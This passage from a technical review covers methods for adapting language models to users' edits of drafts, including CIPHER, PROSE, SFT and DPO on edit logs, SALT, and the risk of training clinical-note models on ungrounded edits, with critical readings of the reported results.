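For summaries, learning a single preference description for everything was worse than learning none. The version that used only the first five edits varied so much between runs that its figure of 65,218 is unreliable, but the version that kept learning from all past edits was consistently worse than no learning. Gao and colleagues suggest that a description makes the model specialise, so the user has to make more edits when the description is wrong. For example, a user who wants a bedtime story has more to change in a list of bullet points than in an ordinary paragraph. A single description did help with emails, where the preferences were less extreme.

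CIPHER also used fewer tokens than pasting past edits into the prompt. For summaries, the MPNET version used twice as many tokens as the baseline with no learning, while pasting in five edits used more than five times as many. For emails, the figures were 1.3 times and 7 times.

### How good the descriptions were

To check the descriptions, Gao and colleagues used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare each one with the hidden preferences of all the sources. They counted a description as correct if it was closest to the preference of the right source. For summaries, the MPNET version in the table was correct 48% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

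CIPHER inferred some preferences easily. By round 19, it had inferred that the user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages. For Reddit posts, the user wanted stories told in the second person. A description sampled at round 14 included only "concise and coherent storytelling", but the one sampled at round 102 included the second person. CIPHER also applied preferences to the wrong source. At round 193, its description for paper abstracts included "whimsical bullet-point summaries with emojis", although the user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages, not abstracts.

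Gao and colleagues found that the most common problem in the failures on summaries was the explanation of the edit. The model often failed to infer that the user wanted short texts, even when her edits clearly showed it. Merging stored phrases also caused some problems. If one phrase was "second-person narrative" and another was just "narrative", the merged phrase tended to keep the vaguer wording.

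The email results are harder to explain, because CIPHER saved the most editing on emails even though its retrieval apparently didn't help there. CIPHER is supposed to work by finding similar past contexts. For summaries, 76% of the documents it retrieved with MPNET and five descriptions came from the right source. For emails, only 25% to 27% of the retrieved documents did, and picking at random among the four sources would give 25%.

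That doesn't fit well with the email descriptions, which were right 36% to 49% of the time. Descriptions taken from random past emails should be right about 25% of the time. One of the published figures may be wrong. If the retrieval figure is correct, most of the reduction in editing on emails must come from something else, perhaps preferences that several kinds of email share, such as being short and clear. In that case the experiment provides little evidence about a user whose emails to her boss and her sister have nothing in common.

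### Small checks with people

Gao and colleagues also ran two small human studies, both on summaries from the MPNET version. In the first, seven acquaintances of the researchers compared 15 pairs of summaries, and a majority vote decided each pair. CIPHER beat pasted-in edits in 11 of the 15 pairs (73.3%). The published paper reports that CIPHER won 23.7% of the time against the oracle, which is impossible with 15 pairs. Three wins would be 20% and four 26.7%, so the figure is probably a misprint for 26.7%.

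In the second study, three people edited 20 summaries, apparently ten from CIPHER and ten from the oracle. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries and 77% of the oracle's unchanged. The total edit distance was 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the oracle, the same ranking as with the simulated user. But people changed only about 21 tokens per CIPHER summary, far below the simulated user's average of 165. The choice of rounds from which the summaries were taken may explain part of the difference. But people also edited the oracle's summaries less, changing about 10 tokens per summary compared with GPT-4's 33.

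In both studies, the researchers told people which style to prefer. The results therefore show that CIPHER's summaries fit an assigned preference fairly well, but not whether CIPHER can infer people's own preferences.

### Rewriting the description until it works

CIPHER explains each edit once and never checks the explanation. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes CIPHER's descriptions of user preferences too generic, and introduces a method that tests a description by writing with it. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) develops this method further under the name PROSE. Both methods learn from demonstrations instead of edits.

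Suppose a user writes the email "Hi Sam, I need the draft by five, thanks", and the current description of her preferences is "informal and brief". PROSE has the model write its own version from that description, and it produces "Hey Sam!! Any chance of that draft? 😊". The model compares the two emails, changes the description to "informal, brief, plain, no emojis" and tries again. It stops when its email matches the user's, when the description no longer changes, or after five attempts.

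PROSE then splits the descriptions from all the attempts into parts and checks each part against up to three of her earlier emails. A model judge scores how strongly each email supports the part, from −2 for a clear contradiction to +2 for clear support. PROSE drops parts whose average score is below a threshold, which was 0.5 for GPT-4o. Suppose the description also included "sets a deadline", and two earlier emails scored 0 and −1 on this. The average would be −0.5, so PROSE would drop that part. CIPHER instead relies on the wording of its prompt to keep such details out.

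### Problems with the PRELUDE benchmark

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also criticized Gao's experiments. To test whether edit cost measures how well an assistant knows the user, they gave assistants different portions of the true preference, from none to all. The correlation between the accuracy of the preference description and the edit cost was only −0.43. Two drafts written from the same preferences could need very different amounts of editing.

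They also complained that the measure assigns zero to any draft the simulated user accepts, so it can't separate an adequate draft from an excellent one. They noted that the preferences for four of the five summary sources included "short", "brief" or "concise", and that the draft influences the user's edits, so the edited version may differ from what the user would have written unaided.

Their replacement benchmark, PLUME, has the simulated user write each text from scratch. A model judge then scores how well the assistant's text shows each part of the true preference. The preferences are deliberately far from a chatbot's normal style, such as writing like an old-time radio broadcast. This makes differences between methods easier to see, but probably also makes the gains larger than they would be for someone who wants slightly shorter emails. PLUME also gives the assistant the user's identity,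 so it doesn't test CIPHER's ability to recognise the context.

### What PROSE improved

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE with four models, the strongest of them GPT-4o, and five texts per user. They put the scores on a scale where 0 is an assistant that knows nothing about the user and 100 is one that knows the true preference. Converting their published averages to that scale gives:

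| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| CIPHER | 40 |
| CIPHER's approach with PROSE's prompts | 61 |
| PROSE | 73 |
| User's past texts pasted into the prompt | 84 |
| PROSE plus past texts | 88 |

PROSE's reported 33% improvement over CIPHER means 33 points on this scale. About 21 of those points come from better-worded prompts. The new ideas, rewriting and checking, account for the other 12, nearly all from rewriting. Checking a description against earlier texts added less than 2 points because the parts it removed seldom affected the writing. Similarly, the earlier version, PREDICT, beat CIPHER by 41 points but beat a simple version of itself by only 9. CIPHER was also at a disadvantage because Gao and colleagues had designed it to learn from edits, and the researchers adapted it to learn from whole texts.

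Pasting the user's past texts into the prompt beat PROSE by 11 points. With GPT-4o alone, the two were about equal. Pasted texts worked best for preferences about format, such as writing in the style of a tweet. The model tended to describe a tweet as a list of features like hashtags and emojis, which leaves out what is obvious from an example. PROSE did better on preferences about tone, such as being sharply critical.

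In Gao's experiments, pasted examples did worse than descriptions, and much worse for emails. The most likely reason for the difference is that PLUME's examples always came from the right user. In PRELUDE the assistant had to find relevant examples itself, and if its retrieval of emails really was no better than chance, most of the examples it pasted in showed the wrong style. A complete text by the user may also be easier to imitate than a draft with her changes. For someone with a strong model and a reliable way to find the right past emails, pasting them in is the obvious thing to try first. However, the user can read and correct a description, and it takes up about a tenth of the space in the prompt. Learning a description takes more tokens, and PROSE used about six times as many as the simple version with the same prompts.

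Sixteen people also compared the final texts. They preferred PROSE plus past texts to past texts alone 69% of the time, and preferred it to CIPHER 92% of the time. This is good evidence that adding a description to examples helps. However, the study didn't include PROSE without examples, and the user preferences again came from the benchmark rather than the participants.

### Keeping a list of preferences

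A simpler approach is to keep one running list of preferences for each user. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had GPT-4o infer preferences from each edit and merge them into the list, without searching for similar contexts. This suits a user whose preferences stay the same, and each participant in the study wrote for only one audience. With simulated users, the list worked better than no learning after a single edit, but further edits didn't improve the results.

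They also tried it with 30 real people, who each edited ten summaries for either children or busy managers. Participants were split between the running list, pasted-in edits and no learning. Only the running-list group of eight made significantly smaller changes to the last summary than to the first. However, everyone in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences, and Gröner and Chiou suspect fatigue, which can make edits shrink over time even if the assistant isn't learning.

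A description in the lists can also be correct but useless. GPT-4o noted that one user had "shortened the summary significantly", but the next summaries were no shorter. The note didn't include the length of the draft or of the user's version, so the model had no length to aim for. A specific limit, such as "under 80 words", would have been a better entry.

Other systems are more careful about what they record. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that plans outreach and writes the emails. Its prompts tell the model to first decide whether an edit concerns format or style. The system learns nothing from an edit that only corrects a date. When it does learn from an edit, it also records the situation, for instance that the user replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks" when first asking someone for available dates.

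CIPHER never removes anything from its history, so it can reuse a wrong description in any later round. The only protection is that better descriptions may outnumber it. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system that tracks whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each stored fragment. If she keeps rejecting "no pleasantries" in emails to clients, the system suggests it less often in similar cases. Tracking these responses would also help when her preferences change. Gao and colleagues mention this difficulty but don't test it, since each source in their experiments kept the same preference for all 200 rounds.

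## Training a model on edited drafts

CIPHER puts what it learns from edits into the prompt. A company with thousands of logged edits can instead train the model on them, either for one user or for everyone who shares the assistant. In the setting that Misra and colleagues study, the company trains on a fixed log, deploys the model, and measures how much users still edit its drafts.

### Three losses for one edit

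Suppose a user changes the draft "Send me the draft please" to "Send the draft today". Here $x$ is her request, $y$ is the original draft, $y'$ is her version, and $c = 0.4$ is the edit cost, adjusted for length.

SFT uses her version $y'$ as the target and minimises $-\log \pi(y' \mid x)$. This loss doesn't include the draft, so the model gets no direct signal that she didn't want "please". In the DPO loss, her version is the preferred text $y_w$, the draft $y$ is the rejected text $y_l$, and the reference model is the one that wrote the draft.

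The third method uses the edit cost as a negative reward. It first trains a cost model $f$ to predict how much she will change a draft, by minimising $(f(x,y) - c)^2$ over the log. Reinforcement learning then looks for a model that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f(x,y)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

This method trains the model using only how much of each draft the user changed, without the user's revised text. If the user changed 40% of a draft, the model is given only that figure and has to learn from other drafts which words were at fault.

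The cost model is also unreliable for texts unlike the logged drafts. If the log contains no poems, the model might predict that she would leave a poem unedited, and reinforcement learning would then train the language model to write poems. In their theory, Misra and colleagues therefore consider every cost function that fits the log about equally well and use the highest cost any of them predicts. They acknowledge that this is usually impractical to compute.

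### From edits to Bradley-Terry preferences

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The balance equation lets Misra and colleagues apply DPO to edits. Under this equation, if the ideal model $\pi^*$ is $k$ times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, then the user is $k$ times as likely to turn $y$ into $y'$ as to turn $y'$ into $y$.

Suppose the assistant always chooses between two emails, writing the polite "Send me the draft please" 80% of the time and the blunt "Send the draft today" 20% of the time. The user changes the polite one into the blunt one in 60% of cases, and the blunt one into the polite one in 5%. By the balance equation, the ideal model writes the blunt email 12 times as often as the polite one.

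Out of 100 drafts, the log will contain 48 edits from polite to blunt ($80 \times 0.6$) and one from blunt to polite ($20 \times 0.05$). The blunt email is therefore the preferred text in 48 of 49 pairs. In general, if $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the user turns $y$ into $y'$, the chance that $y'$ is the preferred text in a pair is

$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, y')}$$

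The balance equation lets one replace the two $q$ terms with $\pi^*(y' \mid x)$ and $\pi^*(y \mid x)$. The ideal model is the reference model reweighted by reward, and here the reward is minus the expected edit cost $c(x,y)$, so $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-c/\beta}$. The reference probabilities then cancel, leaving

$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

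This is the Bradley-Terry model with edit cost as a negative reward.

The example also shows how restrictive the assumption is. The average cost is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for the polite email and $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$ for the blunt one. The formula gives odds of 48 to 1 only if $\beta$ is about 0.056. With only two emails, one can choose $\beta$ to match the odds, but with three emails the same $\beta$ has to match the odds for all three pairs.

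### Users who break the assumption

Deleting text is easier than writing it, so a user who would like a warm greeting may delete a clumsy one without typing a better one. Her edits then almost always remove greetings rather than add them, and the balance equation implies that the ideal email has none.

It also fails for a perfectly consistent user. If she always changes the polite email and never changes the blunt one back, the ratio is infinite, but the ideal model gives some probability to every text the reference model can write. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) trained on professional translators' corrections of machine translations and treated each correction as a preference without noise. They replaced the DPO loss, which always rewards a wider gap between the two texts, with one that is lowest at a fixed gap. With $\beta = 0.1$, training stops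 widening the gap once the edited text's probability relative to the draft's has grown by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150.

The equation also ties the user's edits to how often the assistant writes each text, because the ideal model depends on the reference model. If two emails need the same amount of editing on average, but the assistant writes one four times as often, the user would have to turn the rare email into the common one four times as often as the reverse. She has no reason to care how often the assistant writes either. Misra and colleagues give an example of a user who satisfies the equation, but their formula leaves out the reference model, which amounts to assuming that it writes every text equally often. The user in their example also ignores the draft when choosing what to write.

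The assumption also requires that the user has at least probability $\gamma$ of turning any draft into the best possible text. People who correct a draft tend to stay close to it. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), a study of translation at Amazon, notes that corrected translations keep the vocabulary and sentence structure of the system that produced the draft. This puts $\gamma$ close to zero for any draft that needs rewriting, though it doesn't by itself violate the balance equation, since small changes can be equally common in both directions.

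DPO may still work on edits. It often works even though the Bradley-Terry model it assumes is wrong about real people in several ways. But the theory behind DPO is only weak evidence that it will work on edits.

### What limits each method

For each loss, Misra and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of edits needed to bring the trained model within a given distance of the ideal one.

SFT trains a model to reproduce the edited texts, so if users stop editing halfway to the best text, the model learns to produce half-improved texts. The distance between two models can be measured as the share of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other. If the original model is 0.6 from the ideal one, SFT with unlimited data produces a model at most $(1-\gamma) \times 0.6$ from the ideal, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of the time that users reach the best text. This bound is 0.12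 if they reach it 80% of the time and 0.54 if they reach it 10% of the time. Logging more edits of the same kind doesn't lower this bound.

Deploying the trained model, collecting edits of its new drafts and training again can help. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $1-\gamma$, so even with $\gamma = 0.1$, ten rounds would cut it from 0.6 to about 0.21, given enough data each time. Misra and colleagues analyse this procedure in an appendix but don't test it.

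DPO has no such floor. In theory, its error goes to zero as the log grows, however little users edit, provided the balance equation holds. But it may need a lot of data if the logged pairs don't cover the kinds of text the trained model might write, or if training can push two texts' scores far apart. In the theorem, raising the largest allowed gap between scores from 1 to 5 multiplies the required number of edits by nearly 900. At a gap of 5, users choose the better text more than 99% of the time, so their choices are nearly the same as they would be at a larger gap.

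The cost-based method has no floor either, and its theorem doesn't use the balance equation. But its cost model learns only from drafts the original model wrote. If the original model writes the ideal email 10% of the time, the main term in the data requirement grows tenfold, and at 1% it grows a hundredfold. The requirement also grows with the complexity of the possible cost functions. A cost that depends on tone, audience and topic together is much harder to learn than one that depends mostly on length.

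| Method | Error left with unlimited edits | What raises the data needed | Uses the balance equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Up to $1-\gamma$ of the original distance | A larger set of candidate models | Yes |
| DPO | None | Pairs that miss relevant texts; large score gaps | Yes |
| Edit cost as negative reward | None | Good texts rare among the drafts; a complicated cost | No |

So SFT should do well when users edit thoroughly or the model is already nearly right, and DPO when edits are partial but the pairs are informative. Reinforcement learning should do well when the cost function is simple and the model already writes a good draft sometimes. These are rough guides, because the theorems give upper limits on the error and a method can do much better than its limit. Most of these quantities are also impossible to compute for a real language model.

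### The test with simulated editors

The experiments used Gao and colleagues' two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails, with four kinds of source document each. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the drafts, and Qwen 3 32B simulated a user whose hidden preference depended on the kind of document. Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails from thorough editors, and the same numbers from partial ones. Thorough editors applied every part of the hidden preference, while partial editors applied only some parts, chosen at random, for example changing the narrator but leaving the text too long.

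After training, each model wrote 200 new texts, and a thorough editor corrected them whichever editors had supplied the training data. The table shows the average edit cost per text, divided by the draft's length and averaged over three runs:

| Method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
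| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, the results of SFT matched the theory's prediction. Training on thorough edits reduced editing by over 40%, while training on partial edits reduced it by almost nothing. Thorough edits also worked better on emails, but the difference was small.

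DPO's results fit the theory less well. On emails, it did equally well with both kinds of editor, as expected if it doesn't depend on how thorough the edits are. On summaries, it did worse than no training when the edits were thorough, which its theorem doesn't predict. The likely cause is a practical problem. Models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of tokens. Misra and colleagues cut off text from every method once it had repeated itself for 200 characters. An edit cost above 1 is possible only when the user's version is longer than the draft, so some of DPO's summaries must have been too short by the time the user saw them.

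Misra and colleagues didn't run the cost-based method, citing the difficulty of implementing it. It is the only method whose guarantee doesn't depend on the balance equation, and they don't report whether their simulated users satisfy that equation. They borrowed CIPHER's tasks but didn't test CIPHER itself, so the results don't show whether training on thousands of edits works better than writing a description of the user's preferences into the prompt.

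### Combining the losses

The simplest way to hedge between SFT and DPO is to add them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the imitation (SFT) term. (Misra and colleagues print this as minimising a sum of log-likelihoods, which would make the edited texts less probable, so the sign must be an error.) DPO by itself allows the edited text's probability to fall, and the SFT term penalises any such fall.

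On summaries, the combination did far better than either loss alone. On emails with partial edits, it was no better than the untrained model, although DPO alone had reduced the editing needed by about a third. Misra and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen $\lambda$ badly. They picked the settings that made 200 held-out edits most probable. If those edits were partial too, this method would favour a model that imitates partial edits, whereas the test scored models on satisfying the whole preference.

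Berger and colleagues' translation experiments support the combination with edits by real professionals. They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual model, on 7,000 corrected translations into German and 9,290 into Russian. These are the scores from XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that rates translations, where higher is better:

| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| SFT on the corrected text | 97.0 | 93.6 |
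| Preference loss only | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| SFT, then preference and SFT losses together | 97.6 | 94.8 |
| The translators' corrected text itself | 97.0 | 93.8 |

Before training, the model could already translate into German, and the preference loss worked well by itself for that language. In Russian, the model often translated its instructions instead of the source text. A preference loss only changes how texts rank against each other, so if both the draft and the correction start out very improbable, they can stay that way. SFT has to make good translations probable first. Misra and colleagues didn't try SFT followed by a preference loss, though it may have been less necessary because their model could already write summaries and emails.

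### Choosing a model after deployment

The other way to hedge is to train several models and let users' edits decide between them. The algorithm is a bandit, named after the slot machines a gambler has to choose between. It tries each model once, then in every round $t$ uses the model with the lowest value of

$$\bar{c}_\pi - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_\pi}}$$

where $\bar{c}_\pi$ is the model's average edit cost so far and $N_\pi$ is how often the algorithm has used it. The second term is a discount for models it has seldom tried, since a poor average from a few rounds may be bad luck.

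Misra and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 150, presumably measuring costs in tokens. Suppose that after 100 rounds, model A has had an average cost of 40 tokens over 80 uses, and model B has had an average cost of 120 tokens over 20 uses. Subtracting the discounts of 36 and 72 gives values of 4 for A and 48 for B, so the user gets a draft from A because its value is lower.

The bandit loses some performance by trying out weaker models, and in every setting at least one of the trained models did better on its own. The bandit is still attractive because a company doesn't know in advance which model that will be. Misra and colleagues therefore measure each method's gap to the best method in each of the four settings and compare the largest gaps. These were 0.159 for the bandit and 0.161 for the combined loss, against 0.577 for SFT and 0.870 for DPO. Hedging clearly helps, but the bandit's figure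 varied by about 0.04 between runs, so the bandit and the combined loss are indistinguishable on this measure.

Worst gaps calculated from the averages in the main table would be 0.084 and 0.150, a larger lead for the bandit. The published figures probably come from finding the worst gap in each run before averaging. This penalises a method whose results vary more, and the bandit's results did vary. On emails with thorough edits, it averaged 0.420, slightly worse than any of the three models it was choosing from. A method that only picks among three models can do worse than all of them only by chance, so three runs are too few to settle the comparison.

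The pattern held when Llama 3.3 70B simulated the user at test time, with worst gaps of 0.086 for the bandit and 0.096 for the combined loss. This is a mild change, because the user's list of preferences stayed the same.

With either way of hedging, a system can still misjudge which style the user wants for a document. The model trained with the combined loss on thorough edits sometimes wrote questions and answers for a user who wanted foreshadowing and emojis, and an ordinary paragraph for one who wanted questions and answers. CIPHER made the same kind of mistake.

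### Training on the words that changed

All of these losses treat the edited text as a whole, even when the user changed only one word. For example, a clinician might change "chest pain" in a draft note to "Denies chest pain", which reverses the meaning but keeps both original words.

DPO is poorly suited to edited drafts. Words before the first change contribute equally to both texts, so they cancel. Unchanged words after it don't cancel, because different words precede them in each text. If a clinician inserts "Denies" before "chest pain" at the start of a note, DPO raises the probability of "chest pain" after "Denies" and lowers it at the start of a note, although the clinician had no objection to those words. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), which also deals with clinical summaries, criticizes DPO for the same problem with small edits.

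Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, proposed an early remedy called SALT. (This is a different Yao from the one behind Group Distributional Preference Optimization.) It lines up the draft and the edited version with a procedure much like the one for computing edit distance, then sorts the words into those the user kept, added and deleted. For "Send me the draft please", she kept "Send", "the" and "draft", added "today", and deleted "me" and "please". The loss is

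$$-\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{kept, added}} w_t \log p_t \;-\; \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{deleted}} w_t \log(1 - p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the model's probability for word $t$ given the words before it, and $w_t$ is an adjustable weight. The first sum is ordinary SFT. The second is large when the model still expects a deleted word: at a probability of 0.9, "please" adds 2.3 to the loss, and at 0.1 it adds only 0.1. (One formula in the paper applies the second penalty to added words as well, which contradicts the paper's own description.)

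The edits came from doctors and scribes correcting machine-written notes in their normal work. The training data covered 70 visits to seven physicians, which gave 1,279 short passages, and the researchers trained T5, a much smaller model than today's. They scored the results by word overlap (ROUGE-1). The last column shows how well the model still did on the notes it had originally trained on:

| Training | Clinicians' edited notes | Original notes |
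|---|---|---|
| Before training on edits | – | 36.1 |
| SFT on edited text | 57.8 | 34.3 |
| SALT | 58.4 | 34.8 |
| SFT, with old examples mixed in | 59.6 | 35.6 |
| SALT, with old examples mixed in | 60.4 | 36.3 |

Penalising deleted words gained less than a point. Mixing in one old example for every two new ones gained more and kept the model from forgetting its original task. For the last row, the researchers also applied SALT to the old examples. They had the model write its own version of each note and treated the human-written note as an edit of it.

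SALT's effect on word choice was modest. Compared with SFT, the SALT model reused 5% fewer of the words that clinicians had deleted, but it also used 7% fewer of the words they had added. It did better on medical terms, using 7% more of the medical terms they had added.

Yao and colleagues also report that SALT beat DPO, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.394 against DPO's best score of 0.379, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence is thin, because the model was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the researchers tried only two values of $\beta$. DPO trains a model to favour the edited text over the draft, but the trained model did so in only 48% to 53% of test cases, about what guessing would give. Better tuning might have changed the result.

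SALT also treats a clinician's correction of an error the same way as an edit that reflects a habit of phrasing. Yao and colleagues say that future work should separate the two, and *Actionable Feedback* (2026) cautions against assuming that every edit a clinician makes is suitable for training.

### When the edits belong to an older model

By the time a company has collected enough edits to train a model, it may have a newer model that writes better than the edited texts. Dhaipule and colleagues had this problem with translations into Hindi. They had 24,000 corrected translations from older systems and wanted to improve GPT-OSS, a 120-billion-parameter model. The corrected translations were worse than the new model's output in most respects, but they followed the company's style guide better.

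Imitating such texts makes little sense, and ordinary DPO may also make them more probable. *StalePO* changes the loss in three ways. The new loss tends to lower the probability of both the old draft and the correction, but lowers the draft's more, so the model learns how they differ without copying either. It also adds a penalty whenever the model's own original answer becomes less probable, and it limits how far the model's probabilities may move, both at each token and over the whole text.

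The researchers counted how many translations passed all seven of their quality checks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. SFT raised the pass rate by 1.8 points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4 points, which is within the noise. The new loss raised it by 14.9 points. Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a gain of 13.8 points.

Dhaipule and colleagues write that only the combination of all three changes produces gains, but in their own results the first two changes gave a gain of 7.4 points without the token-level limit. The new loss also made translations less accurate. The share passing that check fell by 5.4 points according to the model judge and by 3.5 according to the translators. The researchers had filtered the Hindi data to keep edits that improved style or punctuation. On Turkish, with 10,000 unfiltered edits, the gain was 4.6 points.

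### Marking passages instead of rewriting them

Editing takes effort, and a user may know that a sentence is bad without wanting to fix it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in long answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ticked reasons such as "too wordy". The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right.

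An answer with three disliked passages gives a chain of four versions. Each version should be better than the one before, so the chain yields three preference pairs. The two texts in each pair differ mainly in one place. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer, so 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs. Reading two answers, marking them and choosing the better one took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than choosing without marking.

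People then compared the trained models' answers to 40 new questions. The table gives Elo ratings, which come from chess:

| Training data | Preference pairs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 |
| SFT on the final rewrites | – | 1377 |
| One original answer preferred to another | 277 | 1465 |
| Answer before and after its first rewrite | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
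| Neighbouring versions, random sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Neighbouring versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The model trained on full chains leads the one trained on ordinary comparisons by 169 points, which means that people would choose its answers about 73% of the time. With only 263 human comparisons spread over seven models, that lead is only just statistically significant, but it was larger in 2,898 comparisons judged by a model.

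The intermediate steps contributed little. Using every step in the chain was 22 points better than pairing the original with the final rewrite, a 53% win rate that could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from having the model fix what people disliked. A writing assistant that recorded each keystroke could build similar chains from users' own edits, but this result suggests they would add little benefit. CH-Wang and colleagues also point out that a half-revised answer may be worse than the original because its style is inconsistent.

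SFT on the rewrites brought no improvement here, although SFT on translators' corrections had produced most of the improvement in Berger's work. One plausible reason is that the model wrote the rewrites itself, so they contained little new wording to imitate. It could still learn from the preference pairs which of its own sentences to avoid. Plain DPO was risky with such similar texts, however, and training on neighbouring versions sometimes collapsed completely. For all the pairs built from rewrites, the loss function that performed best on separate validation data was one that, like Dhaipule's, tends to lower the probability of both texts, but more so for the rejected text.

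## Whether the results hold for real users' edits

In the tests of CIPHER and of fine-tuning on edits, the simulated editors changed a draft only because it didn't match their hidden preferences. Real users also edit to add facts, such as a figure they looked up or something they remembered from a phone call, and these edits end up in the same log as their changes of style.

*Actionable Feedback*, by Jeong, Byun and colleagues, examines this problem in medicine. Some clinicians use software that records their conversation with a patient and drafts the note, which they correct before signing. The researchers studied 30,000 anonymised US visits from one such product, across more than 50 specialties. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit, a change based on information or judgement that the model's input did not support.

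Jeong and Byun did the work as interns at Abridge, an AI documentation company, and three of the other four authors also list Abridge as an affiliation. The data from the visits is private, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

### How a correct edit teaches a model to invent

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she is always tired. Software drafts a note from a recording of the visit: "Fatigue. Order blood tests." Before signing, the doctor sees that another clinic has already done the tests, so she changes the note to "Fatigue. Haemoglobin 9.8, start iron." Her edit is correct and improves the note, but nobody mentioned haemoglobin in the recording.

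SFT on the edited note raises the probability of "Haemoglobin 9.8" given that recording. The model can't learn to predict the number, because nothing in the recording indicates 9.8 and the next tired patient's note has 11.2, but it can learn that notes about tired patients often contain a haemoglobin value. If 30% of the edited notes for such visits include one, the SFT loss is lowest when the model also includes one 30% of the time, with numbers that look like those in the log. Some of these values will end up in the notes of patients who never had a blood test. DPO has the same problem, because it trains the model to prefer the version with the number.

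The developer can still learn from the doctor's edit that the software needs access to test results, but training on the edit doesn't provide that access.

### Where the 45% comes from

A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing an ungrounded edit. One of the researchers then reviewed 20 encounters by hand and confirmed 80% of the flags, so the estimate is $0.57 \times 0.80 = 45.6\%$.

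Twenty encounters are too few for a precise estimate. If 16 of 20 flags were right, the true rate of correct flags could plausibly be between 58% and 92%, which puts the share of notes with ungrounded edits between about a third and a half. That share could be higher, because the calculation corrects for false alarms but not for ungrounded edits that the model missed.

The figure counts any note with at least one ungrounded edit, even if its other edits were good. The researchers also looked only at the "Assessment and Plan", where the clinician gives a diagnosis and the next steps. That section depends heavily on the clinician's own judgement, so ungrounded edits may be less common in the rest of the note.

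### Sorting the edits

To decide which edits a model should learn from, Jeong and colleagues first split each edited note into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each have a single reason. They used GPT-4o to describe the likely reason for each one. They then grouped similar reasons and combined the result with earlier studies of clinicians' edits to arrive at three distinctions.

An edit is clinical if it changes the medical content. Clinical edits correct an error, add something missing, cut something unnecessary, make the wording more specific, or change how certain the note sounds. Turning a paragraph into bullet points is non-clinical.

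A clinical edit is grounded if the model's input supports it. For example, replacing "antibiotics" with "vancomycin" is grounded if the patient's chart names the drug. If the clinician knows the drug only from a conversation, the edit is ungrounded, though it may still be correct.

An edit is global if most clinicians would make it and personal if it reflects one clinician's habits, such as writing "y.o." for "year old". Most personal edits are non-clinical, but some reflect a clinician's preference for more cautious diagnoses or more background detail.

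### Simulated edits with real clinical content

There is no public collection of clinicians' edits to machine-written notes, so the researchers built a substitute from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. They selected 5,821 admissions, each with a clinician's summary of the patient's stay. Three small open models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) drafted new summaries from the notes written before the patient went home.

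GPT-5.5 then simulated the clinician's edits. It first changed the draft's medical content to match the clinician's summary, then did the same for the layout and abbreviations. The researchers call the dataset semi-synthetic because a language model made every edit but took the facts it added from a real clinician's summary. Some of those facts don't appear in the earlier notes, so adding them produces realistic ungrounded edits.

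Nurse practitioners with hospital experience checked 25 of the edits, three to each edit. They rated all 25 as reasonable and found that 21 agreed with the clinician's summary, while the other four didn't change the medical content. However, "reasonable" meant coherent and professionally written. They were told it did not mean they would make the change themselves, so the check doesn't show that clinicians edit this way.

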